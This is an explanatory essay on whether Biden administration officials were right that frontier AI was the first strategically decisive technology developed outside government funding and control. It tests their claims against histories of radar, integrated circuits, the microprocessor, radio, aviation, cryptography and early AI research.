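# Biden officials' concern that transformative AI was being built outside government control

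## What did Biden's officials say about AI being built by private firms?

In October 2024 the White House released Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the first directive of its kind on AI. The officials who presented it stressed that private companies were leading AI's development rather than the government, which had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, space flight and the internet. By the following summer two of Biden's senior advisers, now out of office, were making a stronger claim, that AI was the first technology this important to national security that the government had not funded, or had played little part in. They thought this left the government with less knowledge of AI, and less influence over it, than it had had with earlier inventions.

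### The memorandum and the people behind it

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems that perform at or near the best level of their day. In 2024 these were mainly large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, which can then answer questions, write code or summarise a report. On a White House press call, a senior official tied the term to "the transformer and large language model revolution in AI". The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the type of neural network that underlies these models. Training one takes a great many specialised chips. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were buying those chips and building the models.

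A national security memorandum is a written order from the president that tells the departments and agencies handling defence, intelligence and foreign policy what to do and by when. This was the twenty-fifth in Biden's series, so it is known as NSM-25. Such an order cannot appropriate money, which only Congress can do. It also places no direct duties on private companies, an important limit here because AI is a technology that private companies own. Biden addressed NSM-25 to the vice president, most of the cabinet and the heads of the main intelligence agencies, and added a classified annex on threats from adversaries' use of AI.

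The memorandum originated in Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which covered the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use" of AI across the government. Subsection 4.8 called for a separate memorandum on national security, where agencies run their own computer systems under their own rules. The officials on the White House call said the president wanted the memorandum to keep the American edge over rivals who wanted to use AI against the United States, and to build safeguards so that the government's own use of AI kept the public's trust. The agencies took about a year to draft and negotiate it.

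Jake Sullivan, who announced the memorandum, was Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025. The adviser leads the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates defence, intelligence and foreign policy. According to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he had earlier advised Biden when Biden was vice president and held a senior post in Hillary Clinton's State Department. In technology policy, he was best known for the "small yard, high fence" approach to China, which meant strongly protecting a few critical technologies, especially advanced chips. He now teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School.

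Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber operations, held several posts in the same White House, including special adviser on AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he traced his convictions to the years between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out the "scaling laws", which describe how AI models improve as developers use more computing power to build them. He and a few like-minded colleagues arrived at the White House in 2021 believing that computing power would decide who led in AI, though they could not yet prove it. Sullivan "gave us a lot of rope", Buchanan recalled, while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine occupied nearly everyone else. The scaling laws also help to explain why these officials cared so much about who was paying. If better models require more computing power, only those who can afford the chips can build them, and by 2024 that was a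 small group of very rich companies.

### What they said in October 2024

The first statement came on the evening of 23 October, when two officials briefed reporters anonymously on a White House call. One said that the United States designed the most advanced hardware and was home to the leading AI companies, but that innovation in the current wave had "really been driven by the private sector". The official warned that if the security agencies failed to adopt the companies' technology, the country risked "strategic surprise" from a rival such as China. Nobody on the call described the companies' lead as a problem in itself, and the official wanted the government to "foster that leadership".

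In the memorandum, which came out the next morning, Biden credited American security institutions with having "pioneered technologies such as radar, the Global Positioning System, and nuclear propulsion" (section 1(b)). He then described a "paradigm shift" in AI that had happened "mostly outside of Government" (section 1(d)). He said this was because the new systems depend on unprecedented concentrations of computing power and on deep scientific and engineering skill, much of which is in the private sector.

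Biden did not claim in either passage that government money lay behind every earlier breakthrough, or that AI was the first exception, though together the passages suggest a contrast between then and now. His word "mostly" also leaves room for a public share in AI. The practical conclusions in the rest of section 1 are mild: the government must move "with responsible speed and in partnership with industry, civil society, and academia", or lose ground to its competitors, and it must adapt its organisation and infrastructure to a technology developed elsewhere. Section 3.1 hints at a different concern, that rival states might soon put resources into research that American developers could not match without supportive policy at home, even though private wealth had given the United States its head start.

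Sullivan spoke later that morning at the National Defense University in Washington, to officers and officials who would carry out the memorandum. He said he had spent his years in office asking what set AI apart from earlier advances, "from electrification to nuclear weapons to space flight to the Internet", and he gave three answers.

The first was speed. His example was protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape, which matters for designing medicines. Up to 2018 scientists had established the structures of about 150,000 proteins, some after years of laboratory work. By 2022 a team at Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions. He warned that a military or intelligence application of AI could look fundamentally different in six weeks.

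Sullivan's second answer was that AI's course was uncertain. Some experts told him that capabilities would keep growing exponentially, perhaps bringing a historic shift within the decade. Others expected a plateau, or at least a marked slowdown, and thought the main task was to apply what already existed. Sullivan did not choose between these views, and saw his job as preparing the government for the full range of outcomes.

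Sullivan said that "private companies are leading the development of AI, not the government", and that this made the uncertainty "even more difficult". An official who runs a public programme can ask its engineers how fast they are going and what they expect next. Sullivan had instead spent four years asking the heads of AI laboratories, cloud companies, researchers and campaigners, and their answers differed.

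In the 2024 speech, he contrasted many earlier technologies with only the latest stage of AI. He said "many of the technological leaps of the last 80 years" had grown out of public research, funding and purchasing, and he listed nuclear physics, space exploration, personal computing and the internet. He left out electrification, which had headed his earlier list but predates that period. He also conceded that the Defense Department and other agencies had "funded a large share of AI work in the 20th century", and said the private sector had dominated "much of the last decade of progress".

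Sullivan said the role of private firms in building AI was "in many ways" "something to celebrate". American companies led the world, he said, and it was "a good thing that taxpayers don't have to foot the full bill" for training, which could be staggeringly expensive. He asked officials to be "clear-eyed" about a tension. In his account, the companies had given the country a lead in national security simply by being American, and they were competing abroad with Chinese firms such as Huawei. But the government also had to keep markets open, protect privacy and civil rights, ensure that advanced systems were safe, and prevent their use against the country's own security. Sullivan called the tension "healthy" and judged the government "fully capable" of managing it.

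He welcomed private money for AI training, but he also wanted much more public money for the science around it. He complained that federal spending on research outside defence had dropped that year, and that Congress had yet to fund the science half of the CHIPS and Science Act, a law best known for its subsidies to chip factories, while China was raising its science and technology budget by ten per cent a year.

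### From "many" to "first"

The tone had changed three months later when Sullivan, with three days left in office, telephoned the reporters who write Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column. He warned them that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe, and whether America or China prevailed. They wrote that AI, unlike atomic weapons, space or the internet, was being developed outside government and security clearances, by private companies "with the power of nation-states". This was their summary of what Sullivan had told them, and they did not put the phrase or the historical comparison in quotation marks as his.

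His quoted remarks are more tentative. He said there would have to be "a new model of relationship" between government and companies because of "the sheer capability in the hands of a private actor". The model might consist of "guardrails and regulation" with some government support, or it might involve "something more ambitious than that". He did not know which, and told Axios that some of the smartest people he knew were working on the question. In October he had described a tension that the government could manage. By January he thought the existing relationship was inadequate, though he still did not consider himself an "AI doomer".

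Officials' worry about the government's limited influence over AI had alarmed some people in the industry. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist close to the incoming Trump administration, seems to have taken it as a plan for excessive government control. He had called his conversations with Biden's officials "absolutely horrifying", and Axios reported that he feared they would assert control over AI by keeping it in the hands of a few large companies, choking off start-ups. Sullivan remembered their exchange quite differently. He said Andreessen had urged him to think about how the country would benefit if the world's AI ran on American technology, and that he had found the point fair. The two accounts need not conflict, since Andreessen may have talked to several officials.

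The claim that AI was the first revolutionary technology the Defense Department had not funded dates from March 2025, when Buchanan, who had left the White House, made it in an interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*. He said that funding earlier technologies had helped the government understand them and shape their direction, and that with AI it had neither ability by default. This is the closest any of the officials came to a full argument in their statements.

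The interview appeared on 4 March under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could match people at most intellectual work. Most of the criticism was aimed at the headline. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that AGI would matter greatly when it came but objected that Klein was far too sure it was close. That objection bears on the urgency of Buchanan's case but not on his account of the history. *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, is harder for him to answer. It cites the interview to support a charge against both the Biden and the Trump administrations. The institute argues that Washington has acted as "chief enabler" of the American firms racing towards AGI, through investment, executive authority and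 a deliberate failure to regulate. If so, the government had more to do with the rise of these companies than the picture of a technology built without it suggests, although it could have helped them without understanding or steering what they made.

At the end of The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, host Nathan Labenz asked Sullivan for any last thoughts. Sullivan called AI "the first technology I can think of" with such profound uses in national security that the government "really had very little to do with". He said this was "uncomfortable for a guy who thinks about government policy", and that the wide spread of predictions about AI made it more so. 80,000 Hours' rebroadcast, *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach*, dates the conversation to August 2025.

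That remark is hard to reconcile with his speech the previous October, in which he credited the Defense Department with a large share of the AI work of the twentieth century. "Very little to do with" is fair only if AI means the large models of the last ten years or so. He also hedged, saying this was the first such technology he could think of, at the end of a long interview on other matters. The programme's show notes, credited to an AI note-taking tool, print the sentence in quotation marks without the hedge, which makes an offhand remark seem more considered than it was.

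The written version that followed was again more careful. In *The AI Grand Bargain*, an essay for the November/December issue of *Foreign Affairs*, Buchanan and Tantum Collins (2025), a former director for technology on the NSC staff, contrasted American AI with earlier breakthroughs: nuclear weapons and power, space travel, stealth aircraft, personal computing and the internet. Those technologies, they wrote, came either straight from government efforts or "on the back of significant public funding". They acknowledged that AI too "has roots in government-funded science" and still benefits from public research. But they described scaling it up, which means turning a known technique into very large and capable systems by spending heavily on computing power, as "essentially a private-sector activity". This claim is narrower than Buchanan's in the Klein interview and much easier to defend. They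 also argued that the American way of developing AI, with so little government involvement, was reaching its limits.

The two men made the claim more strongly after January 2025, but mostly when speaking. They kept the qualifications in their writing both before and after that date.

A later interview that Sullivan gave to The Verge, reproduced by TechYes, is weaker evidence. It took place after President Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, one of its most powerful chips, to China. The Verge's writer, not Sullivan, contrasts the motives behind the nuclear and AI races. The writer says the government funded nuclear research mainly for defence, while technology companies fund AI mainly to make money. The article then quotes Sullivan as saying, "Maybe that was a failure of imagination", without specifying what he failed to imagine. He may well have meant the chip sale, which much of the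 article is about, rather than what private leadership of AI would mean.

The other item is an online summary of a podcast with Buchanan, Practical AI's *AI policy and the battle for computing power* (2026), which describes AI as the first revolutionary technology "invented by the private sector in over a century". The summary is a paraphrase, so "invented" may not be Buchanan's word. The word still matters because a private firm can invent something with public money, as defence contractors have often done, so a claim about who *invented* a technology can be false when a claim about who *funded* it is true.

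By October 2026 Sullivan was talking more about what the government should do. He told a Harvard forum that policymakers owed the public a concrete plan with guardrails, which could eventually speed up innovation, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He warned of a "race to the bottom" in which neither the United States nor China took the necessary steps on safety. A year earlier he had been warier of rules, telling The Cognitive Revolution that nobody knew where the technology was going and that the government should prepare tools it could use later, in "careful dialogue between Washington and Silicon Valley".

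### The argument in five steps

None of these officials laid out the reasoning formally, but their statements fit together as follows:

1. AI is strategically decisive: it can shift the military or intelligence balance between major states.
2. Earlier technologies of that kind came from government money.
3. That money gave the government an understanding of the technology and the power to shape it.
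4. Frontier AI did not come about in that way.
5. So the government lacks both by default, and needs a new relationship with the companies.

Officials in the administration agreed on the opening premise. On the White House call, one said the whole approach rested on the idea that frontier AI was "poised to shape geopolitical, military, and intelligence competition". That idea is a forecast, and the experts Sullivan consulted disagreed about how much more AI would do and how soon.

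The second premise, that earlier technologies came from public money, has a weaker and a stronger version. If "many" of them did, as Sullivan said in 2024, then others did not, and a government worried about AI could look at how its predecessors dealt with those. If AI is the first exception, there is no such experience to draw on. Which version is right is a question for historians of technology. The officials gave lists of examples, but a historian would also want to see the cases that might not fit.

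The argument depends heavily on the third premise. Sullivan gave it one sentence in his 2024 speech, saying that the government "took an early and critical role in shaping developments". Buchanan said more to Klein, but the claim that funding brings understanding needs an explanation of how it does so, for example through the scientists a department employs to judge proposals or the reports that contractors must file.

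Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs the qualifier "by default". Paying for research may have taught the government about nuclear reactors, but a government that has not paid for AI research can still learn about AI and influence it. It can test the companies' models, buy them and set terms, hire people who understand them, or pass laws. The argument is most persuasive as a description of where the government starts. The government used to learn about many defence technologies as a matter of course because it was paying for them, whereas it has to seek out information about AI.

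In 2024, the officials proposed modest changes to the government's relationship with AI companies. Biden's memorandum provided for government testing of new models, which companies could choose to join, and for easier government purchasing of their products. He told several departments to use their existing powers to invest public money in strategic AI technologies and encourage private investment. He also told the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to build computing facilities fit for frontier AI where appropriate. When a reporter on the White House call asked whether the companies' voluntary safety commitments should become binding, an official replied that work with Congress was continuing and that the memorandum emphasised "making commitments ourselves as a government". None of the 2024 texts proposed public ownership of the companies or their models. In January 2025, Sullivan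 spoke of "something more ambitious" than regulation and support, but did not say what he had in mind.

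## Was AI really the first decisive technology to come from private firms?

In The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), Buchanan listed technologies from the "last hundred years or so" that he said came fundamentally from Defense Department money: nuclear weapons, space, radar, GPS, and the early days of the internet, the microprocessor and large-scale aviation. He acknowledged that the private sector had done the inventing, so his claim is about who paid for it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict and cooperation between states, makes a broader claim. It describes AI as a break with an older arrangement of public governance and oversight, because private firms built the models with private capital for commercial ends.

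Before testing the list we need some idea of what makes a technology decisive. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a formula. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, political scientists then at Oxford, multiply three things: how important the technology is to a country's economy or armed forces; how far its benefits and dangers fall on people other than those who make or buy it, so that firms and individual military services neglect them; and how far those effects favour one country over its rivals. Because these multiply, a zero anywhere gives zero overall. Machine guns matter a great deal to infantry, but almost any state can buy or build them, so they are not strategic. Who paid for the research does not enter the formula at all. Their examples include railways from 1850 to 1890, electricity from 1890 to 1920, radar from 1930 to 1945 and integrated circuits since 1980,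 a mixture of public and private origins. (They thank Buchanan, among others, for comments on the paper.)

### The officials' own examples

Paying for research is only one of the things a government can do for a young technology. It can also do the work itself, buy the first products, or decide what must stay secret. The answers for Buchanan's seven examples, taking the American story in each case, are roughly these:

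| Technology | Who paid for the early research? | Who did the work? | Who was the first large buyer? | Who set the secrecy rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The US Army | Universities and firms such as DuPont, at government sites | The armed forces | The Army, then Congress in 1946 |
| Radar | The armed forces | Military, university and company laboratories | The armed forces | The armed forces |
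| Space flight | The armed forces, later NASA as well | Government centres and aerospace contractors | The armed forces and NASA | The armed forces, for military systems |
| GPS | The Defense Department | Military laboratories and contractors | The armed forces | The Defense Department |
| Early internet | The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA | Universities and contractors | The Defense Department | Hardly anyone: most of the research was open |
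| Microprocessor | Intel and a Japanese customer | Intel, with the customer's engineer | Makers of calculators and other commercial goods | Intel, as an ordinary business matter |
| Large-scale aviation | The armed forces, a federal research committee and manufacturers | Mostly private manufacturers | The armed forces, in the First World War | The armed forces, for military designs |

Buchanan's claim is well supported for nuclear weapons, radar, space flight and GPS. It is nearly as well supported for the internet, although ARPA did not foresee what its network, the ARPAnet, would become. Ding and Dafoe repeat the familiar account that the military built the ARPAnet to keep information flowing after a nuclear attack, but the managers who ran the project remembered wanting to let researchers share scarce computers. On either account, the internet owed more to chance than to strategy, as Ding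 and Dafoe remark.

In aviation, the answer depends on the term "large-scale", which excludes the first aeroplanes. The microprocessor example seems to be a plain mistake, since "the government" is not the answer to any of the four questions. But a microprocessor is a kind of integrated circuit, a technology that descends from the transistor, and the government did matter in that earlier history.

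### The transistor and the integrated circuit

In 1947, Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor, a small electronic switch or amplifier with no moving parts. According to Slomovic (1988) in *Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation paper on the government's part in the chip industry, the work began because Bell's research director had realised before the war that mechanical relays would not be able to handle the growing number of calls. She reports no evidence that military demand did much to prompt the invention; the telephone system was a large enough customer to justify the research by itself. But physicists had learned a good deal about purifying germanium, the material of the first transistors, from wartime radar research. AT&T's money was also private only up to a point, because the company was a regulated monopoly with an income that ordinary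 firms could not count on.

The armed forces became important customers soon afterwards. They wanted electronics that worked in extreme heat and cold, which silicon could do and germanium could not. Slomovic counts this as a major source of demand for silicon devices. By 1960 federal agencies were taking 48 per cent of American semiconductor shipments by value.

The integrated circuit, which puts many transistors and other components on one piece of material, was developed outside the military's programmes to shrink electronics. During the 1950s each service paid for its own method. The Navy spent about $5 million on Project Tinkertoy, which met its goals just as new transistor production methods made it obsolete. The Army put $26 million into "micromodules", and the Air Force pursued "molecular electronics". Jack Kilby demonstrated an integrated circuit at Texas Instruments in September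 1958, without government funding, though he knew that the military was interested. The next year Robert Noyce, at Fairchild Semiconductor, worked out how to manufacture such circuits commercially.

The government then bought integrated circuits. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to design and make working circuits. Private customers were sceptical. IBM, then the biggest private buyer for every major semiconductor firm, decided against using them in its new System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the prototype of the Apollo guidance computer, and shortly afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Slomovic credits these two decisions with moving the circuits into large-scale production. The Computer History Museum's *1962* records that aerospace systems were the first computers to use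 them. According to the museum, Texas Instruments won a contract in autumn 1962 for thirteen custom circuits for Minuteman II, and by 1965 the missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest single consumer of integrated circuits.

According to figures reproduced in History of Computer Communications, federal agencies bought the entire American output of integrated circuits in 1962, worth $4 million. Their share fell to 85 per cent in 1964, 72 per cent in 1965 and 37 per cent in 1968, although by then the market had grown to $312 million and they were spending far more than before.

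Noyce, who was then running Fairchild's semiconductor division, estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million of government spending had grown into about $100 million of research and development, much of it paid for by companies that the military's support had stimulated. As a manufacturer he had reason to stress what companies spent, but his figures are consistent with a modest public outlay and the prospect of large orders drawing in private money. The historian Brock, in *An Existential Entrepreneur*, goes further and treats the American military of 1940 to 1965 as an entrepreneur. He argues that its planners identified obstacles to the electronics they needed, from fragile parts to manufacturing cost, and worked continuously to remove them.

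Buchanan's claim that chips came from defence money is wrong about the invention of the transistor and the integrated circuit, but largely right about how the integrated circuit became an industry. The government contributed more by buying integrated circuits, which made them profitable, than by funding their inventors.

### The microprocessor

The microprocessor, an integrated circuit that can run a computer program, grew out of a 1969 request to Intel from Busicom, a Japanese calculator maker, for a set of specialised chips. Ted Hoff of Intel suggested a simpler set built around one general-purpose chip, which could be programmed for a calculator or for other uses. Federico Faggin led the design, with help from Busicom's engineer Masatoshi Shima. Intel then regained the right to sell the chip to other customers and launched it in November 1971 as the 4004.

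In about 1970 a Navy contractor finished a set of chips that calculated flight data aboard the F-14 fighter, and some engineers consider it the first microprocessor. But the Navy kept the design secret until 1998, so it had little chance to influence the industry.

By 1971 the government was no longer a large enough customer to support Buchanan's example. According to Slomovic, its share of semiconductor shipments was 13 per cent that year and 6 per cent in 1973, though it recovered to 12 per cent by 1977. Commercial firms were also losing interest in military work. The Pentagon wanted chips that could survive radiation and extreme temperatures, required elaborate reliability checks, and expected suppliers to keep making the same part for the whole life of a weapon, all for orders of unpredictable size. By the end of the decade military systems were using older chips than civilian ones. In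 1979 the Defense Department began a programme to get faster circuits for its own use. Its cost started at about $200 million and was approaching $1 billion by 1988.

The Pentagon was still buying from companies in the region where these firms worked. Lockheed's missile and space division tops Heinrich's list of the largest defence contractors in Silicon Valley in 1990, with $5.1 billion in defence sales and 20,000 local employees. But those employees made missiles and satellites, not commercial chips.

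Commercial software was also advancing much faster than the military's in the 1980s. The Defense Department, whose weapons used some 400 programming languages and variants, tried to impose a single language called Ada, which Ding and Dafoe say cut the military off from commercial advances. One Pentagon executive admitted that almost any existing language would have worked better.

Ding and Dafoe date the strategic importance of integrated circuits from 1980. In 1979, by Slomovic's count, military and aerospace customers accounted for only 10 per cent of American semiconductor sales. The chip, which is on Buchanan's own list, was therefore a decisive technology for which the government had become a minor customer decades before anyone trained a large language model.

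### Radio and the Radio Corporation of America

Radio began as a business when Guglielmo Marconi set up his company in London in 1897, and navies were among its early customers. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021), a study of how electricity changed warfare, describes how ships could hardly function without wireless by the First World War. British listeners broke German ciphers, followed German signals at sea, and intercepted the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States.

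Radio was plainly important in war, and its leading American operator was a subsidiary of a British company. When the United States entered the war in April 1917, the Navy took over or closed nearly all private wireless stations. It also encouraged manufacturers to use one another's patents by promising to protect them from lawsuits. Josephus Daniels, the Navy secretary, wanted to keep radio under naval control permanently, but Congress would not agree.

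In the spring of 1919 General Electric was negotiating to sell the Marconi companies its Alexanderson alternator, then the best long-distance transmitter. Two naval officers, Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, urged the company not to sell, because Britain already controlled most undersea cables and the sale might give it control of transatlantic radio too. General Electric broke off the deal. That October it founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which bought out the American Marconi company. RCA's rules required Americans to hold at least four-fifths of the voting shares, and Bullard represented the government at board meetings, without a vote. AT&T and Westinghouse soon joined, bringing their patents.

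Historians disagree about how much the creation of RCA was the Navy's idea. General Electric had lost its main prospective customer and had commercial reasons to want an American one, and its lawyer Owen Young was at least as energetic as the admirals. But RCA would probably have taken a different form, or appeared later, without naval pressure.

The government had neither invented radio nor paid for most of its development, and it did not own RCA. Its influence came from its wartime control of the stations, its position as a large customer, and an appeal to patriotism that also suited the company's interests. The arrangement left RCA and its partners so dominant that the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit in 1930, and two years later General Electric and Westinghouse had to give up their stakes.

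### Railways, telegraphs, electricity and the aeroplane

The best examples of technologies with private origins come from before Buchanan's hundred years, though even those are mixed. Private investors built Britain's railways. American railways were private companies too, but the federal government gave many of them land and lent money to the first transcontinental line. Samuel Morse asked Congress for money to prove that his telegraph worked, and in 1843 it gave him $30,000 for a line between Washington and Baltimore. The government later declined to buy the invention, and private companies built the national network.

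In January 1862, during the Civil War, Congress authorised President Lincoln to take over any railway or telegraph line that the Union needed. Peacetime rules came later. In his 2024 speech, Sullivan said that early safety standards had let trains run faster. He did not mention that private companies had built the railways, which would have strengthened his case.

He had also listed electrification first among earlier technological leaps, and it counts against the stronger claim. Ding and Dafoe call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, spreads into very many uses, and achieves its full effect only when other technologies change around it. Factories, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rebuilt their machinery so that each machine had its own motor. Ding and Dafoe write that military money helped start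 some general-purpose technologies but is not necessary, and they cite steam and electricity as cases in which commerce came first.

Armed forces had to learn about electricity from private industry. In 1882 the US Navy offered no training in it, so an officer named Bradley Fiske got permission to spend a year at an electrical manufacturer. Ding and Dafoe expect the armies and navies with the strongest civilian industry behind them to gain most from a technology like electricity. They note that Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in battle, in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to use electricity in war as fully as Britain did. On this view a strong private industry is a military asset, which is close to what Sullivan said about American AI companies.

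The War Department gave Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build an aeroplane. His machine fell into the Potomac for the second time on 8 December 1903. Nine days later the Wright brothers, who had paid for their work from the profits of their bicycle business, flew at Kitty Hawk. The Army bought its first aeroplane from them in 1909. Military orders did not make aircraft manufacture a large industry until the First World War, and by then Buchanan's "large-scale aviation" is a fair description. As with the integrated circuit, private inventors succeeded after officials had backed the wrong design, and the government then became a buyer.

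### Cryptography

Cryptography, the science of secret codes, is a technology that the US government once controlled and then lost control of. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, did almost all American research in the field. Leung (2019) examines cryptography, aerospace and biotechnology as the three American cases in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, an Oxford thesis on how states, firms and researchers contend over new technologies.

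The breakthrough was public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published from Stanford in 1976. In older systems, two people had to share a secret key before exchanging messages. With public-key cryptography, each person has two keys and publishes one. Anyone can use the published key to lock a message, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. Strangers could now communicate securely, which made commerce over computer networks practical. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon produced a working method, RSA.

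Public-key cryptography was only partly a private invention. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had discovered the same ideas a few years earlier and kept them secret until 1997. The open research also received public money. Leung identifies the National Science Foundation, a US federal agency, as the main funder of public work on cryptography, even though the government's own code-breakers did not want that research published.

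The NSA tried several ways of regaining control. In 1977 it told a National Science Foundation official that the law gave it exclusive authority over cryptographic research. When he challenged this, it backed down and offered to review grant proposals instead. An NSA employee warned the organisers of an engineering conference that papers on encryption might break federal rules, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the agency blocked two patent applications by researchers outside government under a law on secret inventions, then withdrew both orders after public protests.

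The NSA had more success with a company. IBM had submitted a cipher called Lucifer to become the national standard for commercial and unclassified government data. Leung writes that IBM, at the NSA's insistence, cut the key length by more than half and altered some of the cipher's internal workings. Critics suspected a hidden weakness, but the altered parts turned out to resist a kind of attack that academics discovered only later. The short key did weaken the cipher, and in 1998 campaigners broke it with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

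By then the dispute had moved to products. The government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, so companies had to choose between selling weaker versions abroad and making two products. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key, which investigators could obtain with legal authority. Privacy campaigners and most of the industry objected, an AT&T researcher found a way round the escrow feature in 1994, and very few people bought the device. Several members of Congress introduced bills to loosen the export rules, including one by Senator Patrick Leahy in 1996 that would also have affirmed Americans' right to use any encryption they liked. None became law, but in 2000 the administration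 itself lifted most of the restrictions on commercial products.

Cryptography seems to me the closest historical parallel to the worry about AI, but it fits the claim about funding poorly, because public money supported much of the open research. That money gave the NSA very little control over the results.

### What remains of "first"

The claim is false if "first" means the first decisive technology that private inventors created, and Buchanan did not make that claim. It is almost as weak if "first" means the first to rest on private money, because Marconi's backers, the Wrights' bicycle shop, AT&T's telephone subscribers and Intel's calculator customer all funded earlier ones.

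A third reading is more promising. It treats AI as the first decisive technology for which the government was neither the main funder nor the main customer while it matured. This rules out the aeroplane and the integrated circuit as earlier examples, because both relied on military orders as they developed. It does not rule out electricity, which predates Buchanan's hundred years, or the microprocessor, which falls within them. A defender could reasonably reply that the microprocessor inherited an industry built by the Apollo and Minuteman programmes, so starting its history in 1971 is artificial. But the same reasoning applies to AI, which received public money in its early decades, as Sullivan acknowledged. If the microprocessor's ancestry makes it a government technology, large language models have some claim to be one too, and if only the latest stage matters, the microprocessor is an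 earlier example than AI.

The officials were nonetheless right about a broad pattern, since purely private development seems to have been unusual among the most important technologies of the last century. Ding and Dafoe cite the economist Vernon Ruttan, who studied six general-purpose technologies and concluded that large and sustained government investment had been necessary to speed their commercial development. This need not conflict with Ding and Dafoe's remark about steam and electricity, because a government can speed up a technology it did not start.

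The pattern is also partly due to the officials' choice of examples, most of which date from between 1940 and 1980. The federal government paid for about two-thirds of all American research and development in the mid-1960s, but only about a fifth by the early 2020s. A list drawn from the earlier period will naturally consist mostly of things the government paid for. Leung, writing in 2019, already described global corporations rather than state-funded laboratories as the drivers of strategic technology in general. On her account, AI is a prominent example of a change that was well under way before it.

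The scale of private spending does look new. Ding and Dafoe discuss the political scientist Daniel Drezner's distinction between "prestige" technologies such as space programmes, which are expensive to enter and dominated by governments, and general-purpose technologies, which are cheaper to enter and dominated by private firms. Frontier AI fits neither type, because private firms dominate it even though entry is enormously expensive. The best precedent is probably the railways of a century and a half ago.

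Sullivan's cautious "many" of 2024 is consistent with these cases. Buchanan's "first" holds only if the comparison is limited to the large military projects of the mid-twentieth century and their immediate descendants. Officials facing private AI companies therefore have predecessors to learn from. In 1919 the Navy had just spent two years running the country's radio stations, and it was dealing with one manufacturer that had its own reasons to cooperate. In the 1990s the NSA relied mainly on export licensing to try to restrain a method that anyone could look up in a library.

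## How much of frontier AI did the government pay for?

The US government paid for a good part of the science behind frontier AI, but for very little of the computing that turned it into today's models. Sullivan acknowledged the government's role in the science in his 2024 speech, and Buchanan and Collins limited their claim to scaling up. Whether frontier AI is an exception to the pattern the officials described depends on how far back its history starts.

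### The public roots

The Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, paid for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College whose proposal gave AI its name. Military money soon followed. The Office of Naval Research supported Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a late-1950s machine that learned to tell simple patterns apart by adjusting the strength of connections between artificial neurons. Large language models still learn by adjusting such connections. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, gave large grants with few conditions to AI groups at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. The National Science Foundation (NSF) supported university work on a smaller scale.

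The Pentagon funded research less generously after 1969, when Congress told it to pay only for work directly relevant to military needs. In 1983 its research agency, by then called DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on faster computers and on projects such as a self-driving vehicle and an automated assistant for pilots. The initiative missed most of its goals, and only a small part of it involved neural networks, the kind of program behind today's models.

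Modest grants from several sources kept neural network research going. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known account of backpropagation, a way of training a network by working backwards from its errors. They thanked the Office of Naval Research and a private foundation for financial support. The Air Force supported early work by Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. AI companies now use this method to train language models.

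Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked relying on military funds. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which depends on government grants and private gifts, supported him there. From 2004 it also funded a small programme in which he, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio worked on neural networks, which most of their colleagues then considered a dead end. Some of the public money that mattered most to frontier AI was therefore Canadian, which slightly supports the American officials' case.

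In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network called AlexNet. They trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games, which a university could easily afford. Within four years Google had bought both the company the three men set up and the London laboratory DeepMind, and Sutskever had left Google to help found OpenAI.

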